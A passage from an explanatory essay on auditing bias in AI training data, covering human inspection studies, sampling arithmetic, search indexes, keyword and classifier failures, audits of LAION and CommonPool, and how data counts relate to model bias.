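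People looking for a pattern may also report one that doesn't help tell datasets apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), 20 volunteers studied examples from several large image collections and then guessed which collection each of 100 new images came from. Three noticed that many images in one collection, DataComp, had white backgrounds, which was a real clue. Six said that containing people was a sign of another collection, although all the collections contained people.

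A convincing study of trained auditors would therefore have to mix skewed and balanced datasets without saying which was which, and count false alarms as well as successes. It would need skews of different strengths, including skews in attributes the auditors had no special reason to suspect. Researchers should ask the auditors what they noticed before asking what effect they expected it to have. Even good results wouldn't show whether looking at examples works better than a simple table of counts. Chen and Sundar cite an earlier study by Anik and Bunt in which information about the demographics of training data helped people identify biases.

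### Plots instead of pictures

People struggle to tally by eye, so a researcher can tally for them and ask them to judge a plot. Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, tried this with salary data. They split the data by age and experience and plotted the groups as red and blue dots, without labels or numbers on the axes. Students and colleagues, who thought they were playing a game of spot the difference, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the two groups looked different. The plan was to collect many such answers cheaply and run statistical tests on the plots that most people flagged.

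Tupakula and Shamsuddin conclude that people without training can reliably see disparities, and they report that people flagged plots more often when they showed more imbalance or clustering. Their evidence is weak. They call the study an early pilot and don't say how many people took part or how often each plot was flagged. They tested for a pay gap between men and women in four groups and found a significant one only among older, experienced workers (p = 0.036), whose plot people had often flagged. With four independent tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The average salaries listed for men and women also match, to the second decimal place, the prediction errors listed for a model trained on men, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

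People were also more likely to report a difference when asked whether they noticed one than when asked whether the groups looked similar. The form of the plot probably matters too. In a study of 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, 2021) found that the choice of chart significantly changed how fair a model seemed. Participants' gender and education also affected how fair they thought it was.

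The idea still has some merit, because a plot shows the whole group at once and a gap between two clouds of dots is easy to see. But somebody has to choose the two groups before drawing the plot. Tupakula and Shamsuddin present the method as a way to find bias without sensitive labels, yet their check for a pay gap required knowing who was male and who was female.

### Reviewing a model's recommendations

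Auditors can examine a model's outputs instead of its training data. Many employers already rely on this kind of check. Kyra Wilson, a researcher at the University of Washington, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much such a review achieves. They asked 528 people to choose among applicants for 16 occupations, with advice from a simulated AI system whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), each list of applicants had two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and affinity group memberships indicated race, and the researchers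 controlled the quality of the résumés.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people who had no AI advice, or advice from a neutral system, chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When the system moderately favoured either group, people followed it. When it was severely biased, they still picked the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues report that people's choices could shift even when they thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

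The experiment is persuasive because it compares people's decisions with and without advice. The participants were even-handed as a group without advice, so the advice caused the tilt in their decisions. It is less clear what they noticed. The experiment had 1,526 scenarios, or about three per person, and three short lists are little evidence of a pattern. A recommendation to hire a qualified white man is unobjectionable on its own, as is a correctly labelled photograph of a smiling white man. Someone who saw a table of 300 recommendations broken down by race might have reacted very differently.

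Reviewers in real companies usually see one vacancy at a time too. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that people cannot adequately identify and correct the traces of AI bias in their own decisions, and that rules requiring a human in the loop therefore fall short. Its results support this for case-by-case review. The experiment does not test whether periodically counting whom the system recommends would be a better safeguard.

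### Keeping the bias after the model has gone

Working with a biased model can also change how people judge cases without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) demonstrated this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common. For some, more dark cells meant that the patient was ill, and for others, more light cells did. The task was easy, and people working alone made few mistakes.

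Some participants also saw advice from a fictitious AI system. It was right about 50 of the 60 images and wrong about the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten images, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't.

Two more experiments, with 199 and 197 people, added a second phase. In one, everybody worked alone in this phase. In the other, the group that had had advice lost it and the other group received it. These are the error rates on images with the 40/60 mix:

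| Order of work | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the system kept making its mistake after it was removed. They also tended towards the same answer on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a kind the system had never advised them on. Practising alone first did not protect people. Those in the last row did well until the advice appeared, then made as many errors as anyone else.

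In the second experiment, 58% of participants given the advice said they had detected errors in it, and in the third, 81% of all participants did. But noticing that a system sometimes errs is easier than working out that it always errs on one kind of case, and people would have needed to work out that pattern to know when to ignore the advice.

A newer study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), suggests that warnings help somewhat. People told that the system was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less, and picked up less of its bias, than people told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and biases also worked. People who had both the warning and the advice still made more errors than people who worked without the system.

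A biased system's answers can also influence how people judge faces. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more happy or more sad overall, then saw a biased system's answer and could revise their own. They changed their answers about a third of the time when the system disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

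Most of these participants were students or online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks, and a doctor with years of practice may be harder to sway. But Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts.

People who already use a system are poor judges of whether it is biased, since they may have adopted its standard as their own. It would be safer for an audit to collect judgements from people who have never worked with the system, and to record them before anyone sees the model's answers.

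### Signals that people cannot see

In all of these experiments, a careful person could have found the pattern by looking, but sometimes that is impossible. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images such as X-rays. Radiologists do no better than chance at the same task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, which reviewed the finding. Race here is a social and legal category, and people don't always agree on such labels, but the models' answers match patients' own reports far more often than they would by chance.

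The workshop summary describes several attempts to find out what models respond to when they recognise race in medical images. The effect appears in X-rays and CT scans, and in images of the chest, breast, hand and neck, so it doesn't depend on one part of the body. It also appears in data from outside the original collections. Researchers used maps of the regions that most influenced a model to choose which parts of an image to cover, which reduced the models' success but did not eliminate it. Separating the lungs from the rest of the chest had a similar result. Blurring the images, adding noise or lowering the resolution weakened the signal without removing it, and a model could still recognise race in a photograph of an image on a screen.

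These tests rule out simple explanations, such as a telltale mark in one corner, but they don't identify the cause, which was still unknown at the time of the workshop in 2023. One suggestion was that the models detect differences between groups in general health and severity of disease. If so, race would be a familiar kind of confound, which the models detect by combining many faint differences in a way no radiologist has learned to do.

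A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it when diagnosing. But suppose a hospital has missed more diagnoses among Black patients, so more of their X-rays are wrongly labelled "healthy". A model trained on those labels could learn to call Black patients' X-rays healthy more readily, and a radiologist who looked through the training images would see no sign of race. The hospital could still find the skew by comparing the labels with patients' recorded race and later diagnoses, if it had kept those records.

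## Sampling and searching the data

A hospital that compares its labels with its patients' records can find a skew by counting. Web collections come without such records, so an auditor has to produce the counts, either by reading a random sample and generalising from it or by having a program search the whole collection for particular words. Sampling measures common content well but usually misses rare content, which a search can find in seconds if the auditor can put it into words.

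### How many documents to read

Suppose a share *p* of the documents in a collection have some property. A random document lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random documents all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, an auditor needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to equal 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is very close to −*p*, so the auditor needs about 3/*p* documents.

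If a property occurs in 1 document in 100,000, a reviewer who reads 300,000 randomly sampled documents will probably find only a few examples. At a minute per document, the reading would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

| Share of documents with the property | Documents needed | Reading time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
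| 7 in 100,000 | 43,000 | 710 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 50,000 hours |

The middle row shows the share of African American Language in the corpus where it was least common. Someone reading a sample would also have to recognise the dialect on sight.

A single example does not show how common a property is. An auditor needs about 100 examples for an estimate that is probably within 20% of the true figure, which means reading 10 million documents if the property occurs in 1 in 100,000. If 10,000 random documents contain no examples, the property could still occur in as many as 3 in 10,000 documents, or 3 million in a collection of 10 billion.

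A random sample of 3,000 documents is as informative about 10 billion documents as about 10 million, because the formula does not include the size of the collection. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) criticises earlier research for relying on small samples, such as a study that covered 1% of the files in Common Crawl. A sample of that size is ample for studying anything common, but samples can indeed miss rare clusters, as the paper argues. If one website supplies 10,000 of the 10 billion pages, an auditor would have to draw 3 million pages to be confident of finding at least one from that site.

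### Common tilts and stratified samples

Many of the biases people worry about are common enough that an auditor can measure them well with a modest sample. Suppose that 80% of the sentences in a corpus that refer to a nurse by a pronoun use "she". The margin of error for a share *q* in a random sample of *n* items is about 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). With 1,000 such sentences, the margin is 2.5 percentage points, so the auditor would almost certainly detect the skew. Even with 100 sentences, it would be only 8 points. But the auditor still has to think of recording the pronoun, just as viewers of the happy and sad faces had to think of tallying race.

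A purely random sample can waste most of the reading time. If 1 document in 1,000 mentions a nurse, an auditor would have to draw about a million documents to collect 1,000 that do. Stratified sampling reduces this waste. The auditor divides the collection into groups, draws a separate random sample from each, and weights each result by the group's share of the collection. For example, the auditor can read 500 documents in each of ten languages, even if nine of them are scarce.

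An estimate for the whole collection has to weight the rates in flagged and unflagged pages by each group's share of the collection. Suppose a word list flags 1% of pages, and a reader finds hostile text in 100 of 500 flagged pages and 1 of 500 unflagged pages. The estimate is then 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.4%. About half of that comes from the single hostile unflagged page, because unflagged pages make up 99% of the collection. If the reader had found no such page, the estimate would have been about 0.2%, and with two it would have been about 0.6%. Auditors who check only flagged pages therefore leave out the least certain part of the estimate.

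Researchers sometimes stratify a sample to collect difficult cases and do not reweight the results, as Stranisci and colleagues did with their 500 sentences. Such results do not estimate rates for the web.

### How a search index works

Scanning all 15 trillion tokens for every question would be far too slow, so search software reads the collection once and builds an index, like the one at the back of a book. For every word, this "inverted index" lists the documents that contain it and the positions where it occurs. A search for two words then only has to compare the lists for those words.

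Altemir Marinas and colleagues built such an index with Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, for about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text. The text came from a version of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb, that a Swiss project had filtered to train its own model. Their program removes web formatting, splits the text into words, lowercases them, strips accents, drops very common English words and cuts the rest to a stem, so that "climates" becomes "climat". It processes queries the same way. Users can search for documents containing any of several words, all of them, an exact phrase, or a phrase with a word or two between its terms. A "fuzzy" search also matches words misspelled by one or two letters.

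Indexing the 634 gigabytes of German text took nearly eight hours. Most kinds of search then took less than 0.2 seconds on average. Fuzzy searches averaged about 3.5 seconds, although the abstract states that every search took less than two. The match counts may be too low, because Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 by default. Average counts for the three large languages were between about 4,500 and 9,400, which suggests that many searches reached this limit.

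In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) combined an Elasticsearch index with a program that goes through an entire collection and counts whatever the user specifies. They applied it to ten collections totaling 35 terabytes. Some of the counts can be made without guessing which words to search for. By counting web addresses, for example, they found that one shopping platform's image server supplied about 6% of the documents in LAION-2B-en, a large set of captioned images. About half of the documents in that set were exact duplicates.

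An inverted index works word by word, so for long exact strings researchers use a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to one another in the list, and a program can find the first and last in a few steps and subtract to get the count. The tool infini-gram does this, but its index takes up six times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text. It keeps a small fraction of the sorted list and a compressed, rearranged copy of the text, and recalculates the missing entries from these as needed. One machine took 50 days to index 46 terabytes. Counting a short string takes at most 0.4 seconds, and anyone can do it on a public web page.

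This gives an auditor exact counts with no sampling error, but even simple queries can give misleading counts. Infini-gram mini matches characters, not words, so a search for "he is a nurse" also counts every "she is a nurse". An auditor who overlooked this would find at least as many male nurses as female ones in any corpus. Putting a space before "he" prevents this but misses sentences that begin with "He".

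### How keyword lists fail

Most searches for harmful or biased text start from a list of words, and many of the matches are harmless. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched the German text for "halt die Fresse", a rude way to say "shut up". The best matches included a translation page, a joke encyclopedia entry, a collection of sayings and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. A search for "vaccines cause autism" in an English collection returned some pages that made the claim, but also a parenting site that rejected it and reports of court rulings against it. The number of matches measures how much people discuss a claim, which can be a poor guide to how many believe it.

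Searching for words that describe groups of people is also unreliable. In *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of image captions, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had to exclude "white" and "black" because the captions containing those words were overwhelmingly about clothes. These are the most common English words for describing race, which is one of the first attributes an auditor of bias would want to count.

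The share of false matches also varies between collections. Elazar and colleagues used a digit pattern to search for phone numbers, then checked 100 random matches from each collection. In C4, 92 were real phone numbers, but in LAION-2B-en only 7 were. Such a check takes an hour or two, and an auditor should repeat it for every new collection.

What a list misses is much harder to find, because hostile or sexual text often contains none of the expected words. Stranisci and colleagues quote an advert in which a "young woman of high level" offers a courteous man "a very exclusive service". None of the four filters they tested flagged it. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, a model designed to screen chatbot conversations put 2,948 in its category for toxic and harmful depictions. Those labels are uncertain too, because the two annotators would have kept most of what such models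 flagged. Finding out how much the lists miss would require people to read a random sample of unflagged text.

Word lists rarely cover more than a few languages. Hong, Agnew and colleagues identified English in 35.5% of a sample of captions from DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, so an English list would miss nearly two-thirds of the sample. Search software can also introduce errors. Removing accents turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already), and rules for shortening English words do not work well for German ones.

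Image captions may be missing or uninformative. A survey of the million most popular home pages, cited by Hong, Agnew and colleagues, found that 22.1% of images had no descriptive text. Of the images with text, 10.9% had an uninformative word such as "blank". A caption search for race or emotion would miss a photograph of a sad Black man captioned "IMG_2041".

### Hateful captions in LAION

Some audits replace the word list with a classifier and run it on a sample. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues tested whether a dataset becomes more hateful as it grows. They compared two public sets of captioned images, LAION-400M (about 400 million) and LAION-2B-en (about 2 billion). They sampled 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two sets, 16 million in all. A classifier then scored each caption from 0 to 1 separately for hateful, targeted and aggressive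 speech. A caption counted as hateful if any score exceeded 0.5.

The rate was 0.298% in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger one. Birhane and colleagues report this as an increase of "nearly 12%", a cautious figure they calculated by comparing the highest plausible rate for the smaller set with the lowest plausible rate for the larger. The central estimates differ by about 15%, which amounts to 46 more such captions per 100,000 in the larger set.

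With samples this large, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the audit does not show that dataset size itself caused the increase. LAION's makers lowered a quality threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two releases and may have drawn on worse parts of the web, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Two datasets are also too few to establish a trend.

The result also depends on a single classifier, whose accuracy on these captions nobody measured. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a complaint that government spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs. Many readers would call that caption a political opinion. The rates show how much hateful text there is but not which groups it is about, so they do not measure bias. Captions seldom state a person's race or sex, but machine labelling of LAION-400M has since helped to supply this information.

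Two other findings seem more useful for auditors. First, some captions describing sexual violence against women accompanied inoffensive pictures, so a filter that examined only the images would keep these pairs. Second, a sample supports conclusions only about the dataset it came from. Applying the smaller dataset's rate to LAION-2B-en gives at most 7.1 million hateful captions, but direct sampling put the number at 7.9 million or more.

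### Personal data in CommonPool

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough combination of sampling and searching. It concerns privacy, but its methods would work equally well for bias. The makers of CommonPool warned users that the collection very probably contained sensitive data and supplied software that blurs faces by default. To examine what remained, the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, 12.8 million samples, and used software to read any text inside the pictures so that they didn't have to rely on captions.

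They searched this text for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" to find job applications. The search led to 3,634 downloadable images, and people looked at each one. Only 805, fewer than a quarter, were legible documents that did not look fake. For 168 of the 805, the researchers found a real person online who matched the document in at least three details. Scaling this up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents in the whole collection. The true number is probably higher, because the search used English words and many applicants have no public profile. Some documents stated the applicant's race, religion or disability. Other searches turned up passports, credit cards and children's birth certificates.

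The test of face blurring ran a second detector on 100,000 random images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. People checked these and confirmed 854 real human faces, which implies that the whole collection has 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. This estimate excludes faces that both detectors missed.

The faces the software missed were smaller and darker on average than the ones it caught. The darkness may reflect lighting instead of skin colour, but other research has found that face detectors perform worse on darker skin. The blurring may therefore protect some groups less than others, which an auditor could test by labelling skin tone in a sample of both missed and caught faces.

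This audit is persuasive because people inspected the matches before extrapolating from them, but that checking also limits the method's scale. Hong, Hutson and colleagues write that it confined them to millions of samples instead of billions. They left about 14,000 more samples with résumé-related captions unannotated because there were too many.

### What the filters remove

Auditors can apply the same methods to the text and images that a filter discards. They estimate each group's pass rate, which is the share of its material that the filter keeps, and compare the groups. The blocklists described earlier had a comparatively low pass rate for text about transgender people. They also filter text about women and men differently. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that the list of sexual vocabulary accounted for 61.4% of those mentioning women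 and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

The same list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1%. A rate that high may come from one repetitive kind of page, such as an advert, so an auditor should read the sentences before concluding anything about the region.

Filters that have nothing to do with offensive content can also favour some groups. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, measures how well a caption fits an image. The makers of several large datasets have used it to discard poor matches, and one standard setting keeps the best 30% of pairs. Hong, Agnew and colleagues applied this setting to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. They estimated the language, age, sex and location with software, from samples of various sizes:

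| Material | Share that the filter kept |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Captions in English | 48% |
| Captions in other common languages | 0–35% |
| Women who looked 40 to 69 | 20–24% |
| Men who looked 40 to 69 | 28% |
| Girls and women who looked under 20 | 24–28% |
| Boys and men who looked under 20 | 23% |
| Websites hosted in India | 43% |
| Websites hosted in Japan | 10% |

There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong, Agnew and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of the group that was already smaller. Captions with words such as "gay" and "lesbian" were among the least likely to pass the filter.

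Some differences ran against expectations. Captions with the word "Christian" also had a low pass rate, websites hosted in India had a higher pass rate than those in any other country with enough data, and images that software classed as Black passed more often than those it classed as white. The audit cannot establish why any group's pass rate was high or low. A group's images may come from websites with careless captions, in which case even an impartial filter would discard more of them. The model would still be trained only on the images that remain.

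Text filters show similar patterns. Hong, Agnew and colleagues cite a study in which a quality filter modelled on the one used for GPT-3 preferred writing from schools that were larger, wealthier and more urban. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains how minority dialects and less common languages can disappear from training data even without a list of forbidden words. Software that identifies languages makes more mistakes on them, and the models that then judge quality were trained on a narrow range of text.

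There is still a good case for filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that common training collections have contained abusive and even illegal material. It suggests that developers share filters for child abuse images and instructions for biological weapons. But *What Are They Filtering Out?*, which surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe, found that reducing harmful text also left vulnerable groups less represented in the data. Developers could limit this damage by measuring pass rates for different groups before they adopt a filter, which would cost little compared with training a model.

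### Who can do this

All of these methods require the data itself, which most developers of leading commercial models withhold. Disclosure rules call only for summaries, which nobody can sample or search. Elazar and colleagues observe that even if OpenAI or Google shared its data, it would be unclear where to begin. Better tools have made this less of a problem since 2023, but outsiders can't use them without the text.

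Even public datasets are hard to audit. LAION-2B-en takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues sampled it because they could not afford to process it all. They point out that examining such a dataset takes more resources than assembling it, and usually falls to people with less money. The makers of CommonPool distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images, and by April 2025, 21.4% of the links in Hong, Hutson and colleagues' sample no longer worked. A model trained in 2023 may therefore have learned from images that auditors can no longer retrieve. Measuring a filter's pass rates also requires the unfiltered data, which dataset makers often do not publish.

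Developers could let outsiders run counts on private data without handing over the text. For now, auditors of closed models can search public web crawls as a substitute, since these models probably learned from much of the same material. But auditors can't tell from the crawls what the developer filtered out, or how many times the rest was repeated in training.

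## Labelling the whole dataset by machine

Many captions leave out a person's sex or race, so a caption search cannot reliably count the women or the Black people in a collection of photographs. A model that examines the pictures can label each person in them, and an auditor can then count the labels, even when the collection is too large for people to inspect. The method's weakness is that the labelling model makes mistakes and has biases of its own.

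### Deciding what to label

Someone first has to decide what the model should look for. The SoUnD framework, which Díaz and colleagues designed for this purpose, sorts the possibilities under three questions: who is in the data, what is in the data, and how the two are associated. For the first, auditors look for people and for signs of social identity, such as dialect or skin tone. For the second, they measure topics, sexual content and the origins of the material. For the third, they examine how the data depicts people, for instance whether words for one group repeatedly appear alongside one topic.

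Combining every group with every kind of content would produce too many results to use. Díaz and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the most general question, whether the data depicts people, and then asking more specific ones. For each analysis, the auditor notes the reason for it, the effort and tools it takes, the result and any action that follows. The auditor also notes whether the analysis counts something in the data itself, such as a word, or counts a classifier's guesses, as most analyses of images do.

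When Díaz and colleagues tried the framework on LAION-400M, they found that terms for sexual identities often appeared with sexual topics. Even for "heterosexuality", the most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". The developer of an image generator might well want to remove sexual content, but doing so could delete nearly half of the instances of some identity terms. The developer would miss this effect if they measured only sexual content.

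The framework has no standard list of identities, because the signs of identity vary by place and change over time. Hispanic surnames are common in Latin America and the Philippines, and a list of words about disability written today would differ from one written 30 years ago. This flexibility seems sensible, but it means the auditor must choose the attributes.

### Labelling 200 million people

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every person in the dataset. They used 376 million captioned images they had collected in 2022, about 91% of the original set.

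The researchers began with YOLO11, an object detector that draws a box around each person in a picture. They set it to accept doubtful detections so that it would miss as few people as possible, and it produced 276.8 million boxes. One person checked 200 images and found 82.5% of them entirely correct. In 10%, the detector had put a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. The researchers discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels. They chose this limit by shrinking photographs that people had already labelled until a model's answers no longer reliably matched the labels. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

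Next, three models that can answer questions about pictures labelled each box in a sample of 3 million as showing only men, only women, both, or nobody whose sex was clear. All three gave the same label to about 73% of the boxes. From these, the researchers assembled a training set of 100,000 boxes, 25,000 for each label. The three models rarely agreed on "both", so some of those labels rest on only two models. The researchers trained a small classifier on this set and used it to label all 199.9 million boxes.

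For race and ethnicity, they first searched the captions for country names and words for ethnic groups, and collected a million candidate boxes for each of seven categories. A box entered the training set only if all three models chose the category that its caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino".

On boxes held back from training, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.3%. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the test boxes also came from the ones on which the models had agreed. The race classifier did particularly well on "Latino", perhaps because the models had rejected 97% of the candidates and kept people who closely fit a stereotype. On two other datasets, which people had labelled, the gender classifier was right 95% and 90% of the time.

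Finally, two people labelled 648 of the images by hand. The classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes labelled a mostly hidden person as male or female, apparently based on clothing, when the annotators had chosen "unclear". Race was much harder to label, both for the annotators and for the classifier.

### Who appears, and beside which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, and only 17% of the images show both. The classifier marked race as unclear in more than half of the boxes. It labelled about 28% of all boxes white, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. The true share of white people is probably higher, because in testing the classifier marked white people as unclear more often than people from other groups.

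Labels taken from the pictures also get around a problem with caption searches, in which "black" and "white" mostly describe clothes. Girrbach and colleagues selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset:

| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
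| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People who looked Middle Eastern were thus about three times as common in pictures captioned with these words as in the dataset overall. A picture captioned with "arrest" or "assault" may show a police officer or a victim, so the captions do not necessarily call these people criminals. The list also includes "battery", which in a caption often means a phone battery. Someone would have to read a few hundred of the matches to learn how much these ambiguities affect the result.

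The choice of measure also affects which group seems worst off. Among non-neutral captions, a program that scores the sentiment of words rated 33% of those for men negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. But a hate-speech classifier, the same kind that Birhane and colleagues ran on samples, gave higher scores to captions for women, and many of the high scores were for sexual content. An auditor who looked only at sentiment would conclude that the captions treat women better than men.

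### From the data to the models

A skew in the data affects users only if a model learns it. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender, using more than 2,000 words for occupations and social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and a smaller set that also covers traits. For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

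They compared these shares with two kinds of model. One was CLIP, in versions trained on LAION-400M. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, and scores how well they match by how similar the lists are. The researchers measured its bias for a word *c* as

*d*(*c*) = (mean similarity of *c* to pictures of women − mean similarity of *c* to pictures of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

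so a positive value means that CLIP associates the word more with women. The other was Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. They had it produce about 100 usable pictures for each word, with prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", and calculated the share that showed women.

Girrbach and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a model's bias for each word from the share of women in the data. They measured the fit by *R*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the variation left around the line to the total variation. *R*² was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the test photographs, and about 0.64 for Stable Diffusion. They summarise this as a linear fit predicting 60 to 70% of gender bias.

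An auditor who has these counts can therefore guess fairly well which words a model associates more with men, which helps in deciding what to test. But the 60 to 70% figure describes differences between words, so it does not mean that the data causes that share of a model's bias about sailors.

*R*² also doesn't measure the size of the bias. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures for three occupations in the data, and 10%, 40% and 70% of the pictures a model generates. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so *R*² is 1, even though the model shows a smaller share of women than the data for every occupation. The real models also leaned towards men. Words that appeared equally often with women and men in the data tended to be closer to men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for many words that appeared mostly with women.

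The fit was poor for crime words and personality traits, and the results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. The match may also look closer than it is, because one of the three models that labelled the dataset also judged the sex of the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures. If that model tends to call a half-hidden person in overalls a man, for example, it will make the same errors in both places.

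### Changing the data to see what happens

A correlation cannot show that the counts cause the bias. To test that, researchers have to change the data and train again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. They found professions for which the model showed a gender stereotype, swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned them, and repeated a short stretch of training. The stereotypes weakened in both model sizes they tried. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar experiment on small language models. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word clearly reduced bias, while adding the same number of random duplicates as a control reduced it only slightly.

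Co-occurrence is only part of the explanation. Nadkarni and colleagues also removed documents in which the two halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", appeared together. The model learned fewer of these facts, but its accuracy was still at least 30 percentage points higher than it would have been if it had always guessed the most common answer.

For CLIP, the best evidence comes from *CLIP the Bias*, in which Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models on a billion captioned images each. Balancing women and men across occupations reduced the models' bias but was not enough to make them behave fairly. One possible reason is that models also learn from proxies. For example, a model may connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which appears with men elsewhere in the data. But when the researchers also balanced proxies such as "computer"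 and "briefcase", the link between gender and occupation got stronger, probably because the added requirements conflicted with the original ones.

The order of the training data also mattered. A model's general lean towards one gender depended heavily on the data it was trained on last, even if that was only 10% of the total. The links it learned between gender and occupation depended on the total amount of balanced data, whether that data came early or late. Two models trained on the same pictures in a different order could therefore differ in their general lean, and nobody could predict this from counts of the dataset.

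Comparing the size of a bias in the data and in a model is also difficult, because training captions and prompts can differ in what they mention. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with training images whose captions named those occupations. On average, the model's pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split between women and men. But captions often mention a person's sex when it is unusual for the job. Captions stated the sex for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics, while the researchers' prompts never stated it. When they used only training images whose captions resembled the prompts and did not mention sex, the gap fell to 4.35 points, so much of the apparent amplification came from differences between the captions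 and the prompts.

### When the labeller is wrong

Every count so far depends on a classifier, and for rare properties even a good classifier gives bad counts. Suppose that 0.1% of a million documents are hostile to some group. The classifier finds 90% of the hostile documents (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
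| Hostile | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not hostile | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged documents, about 8%, are hostile. An auditor who reported the flagged share of the dataset, 1.09%, as the hostile share would overstate the number of hostile documents elevenfold.

If the auditor knows the error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. Where *p* is the flagged share, the true share is

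π = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

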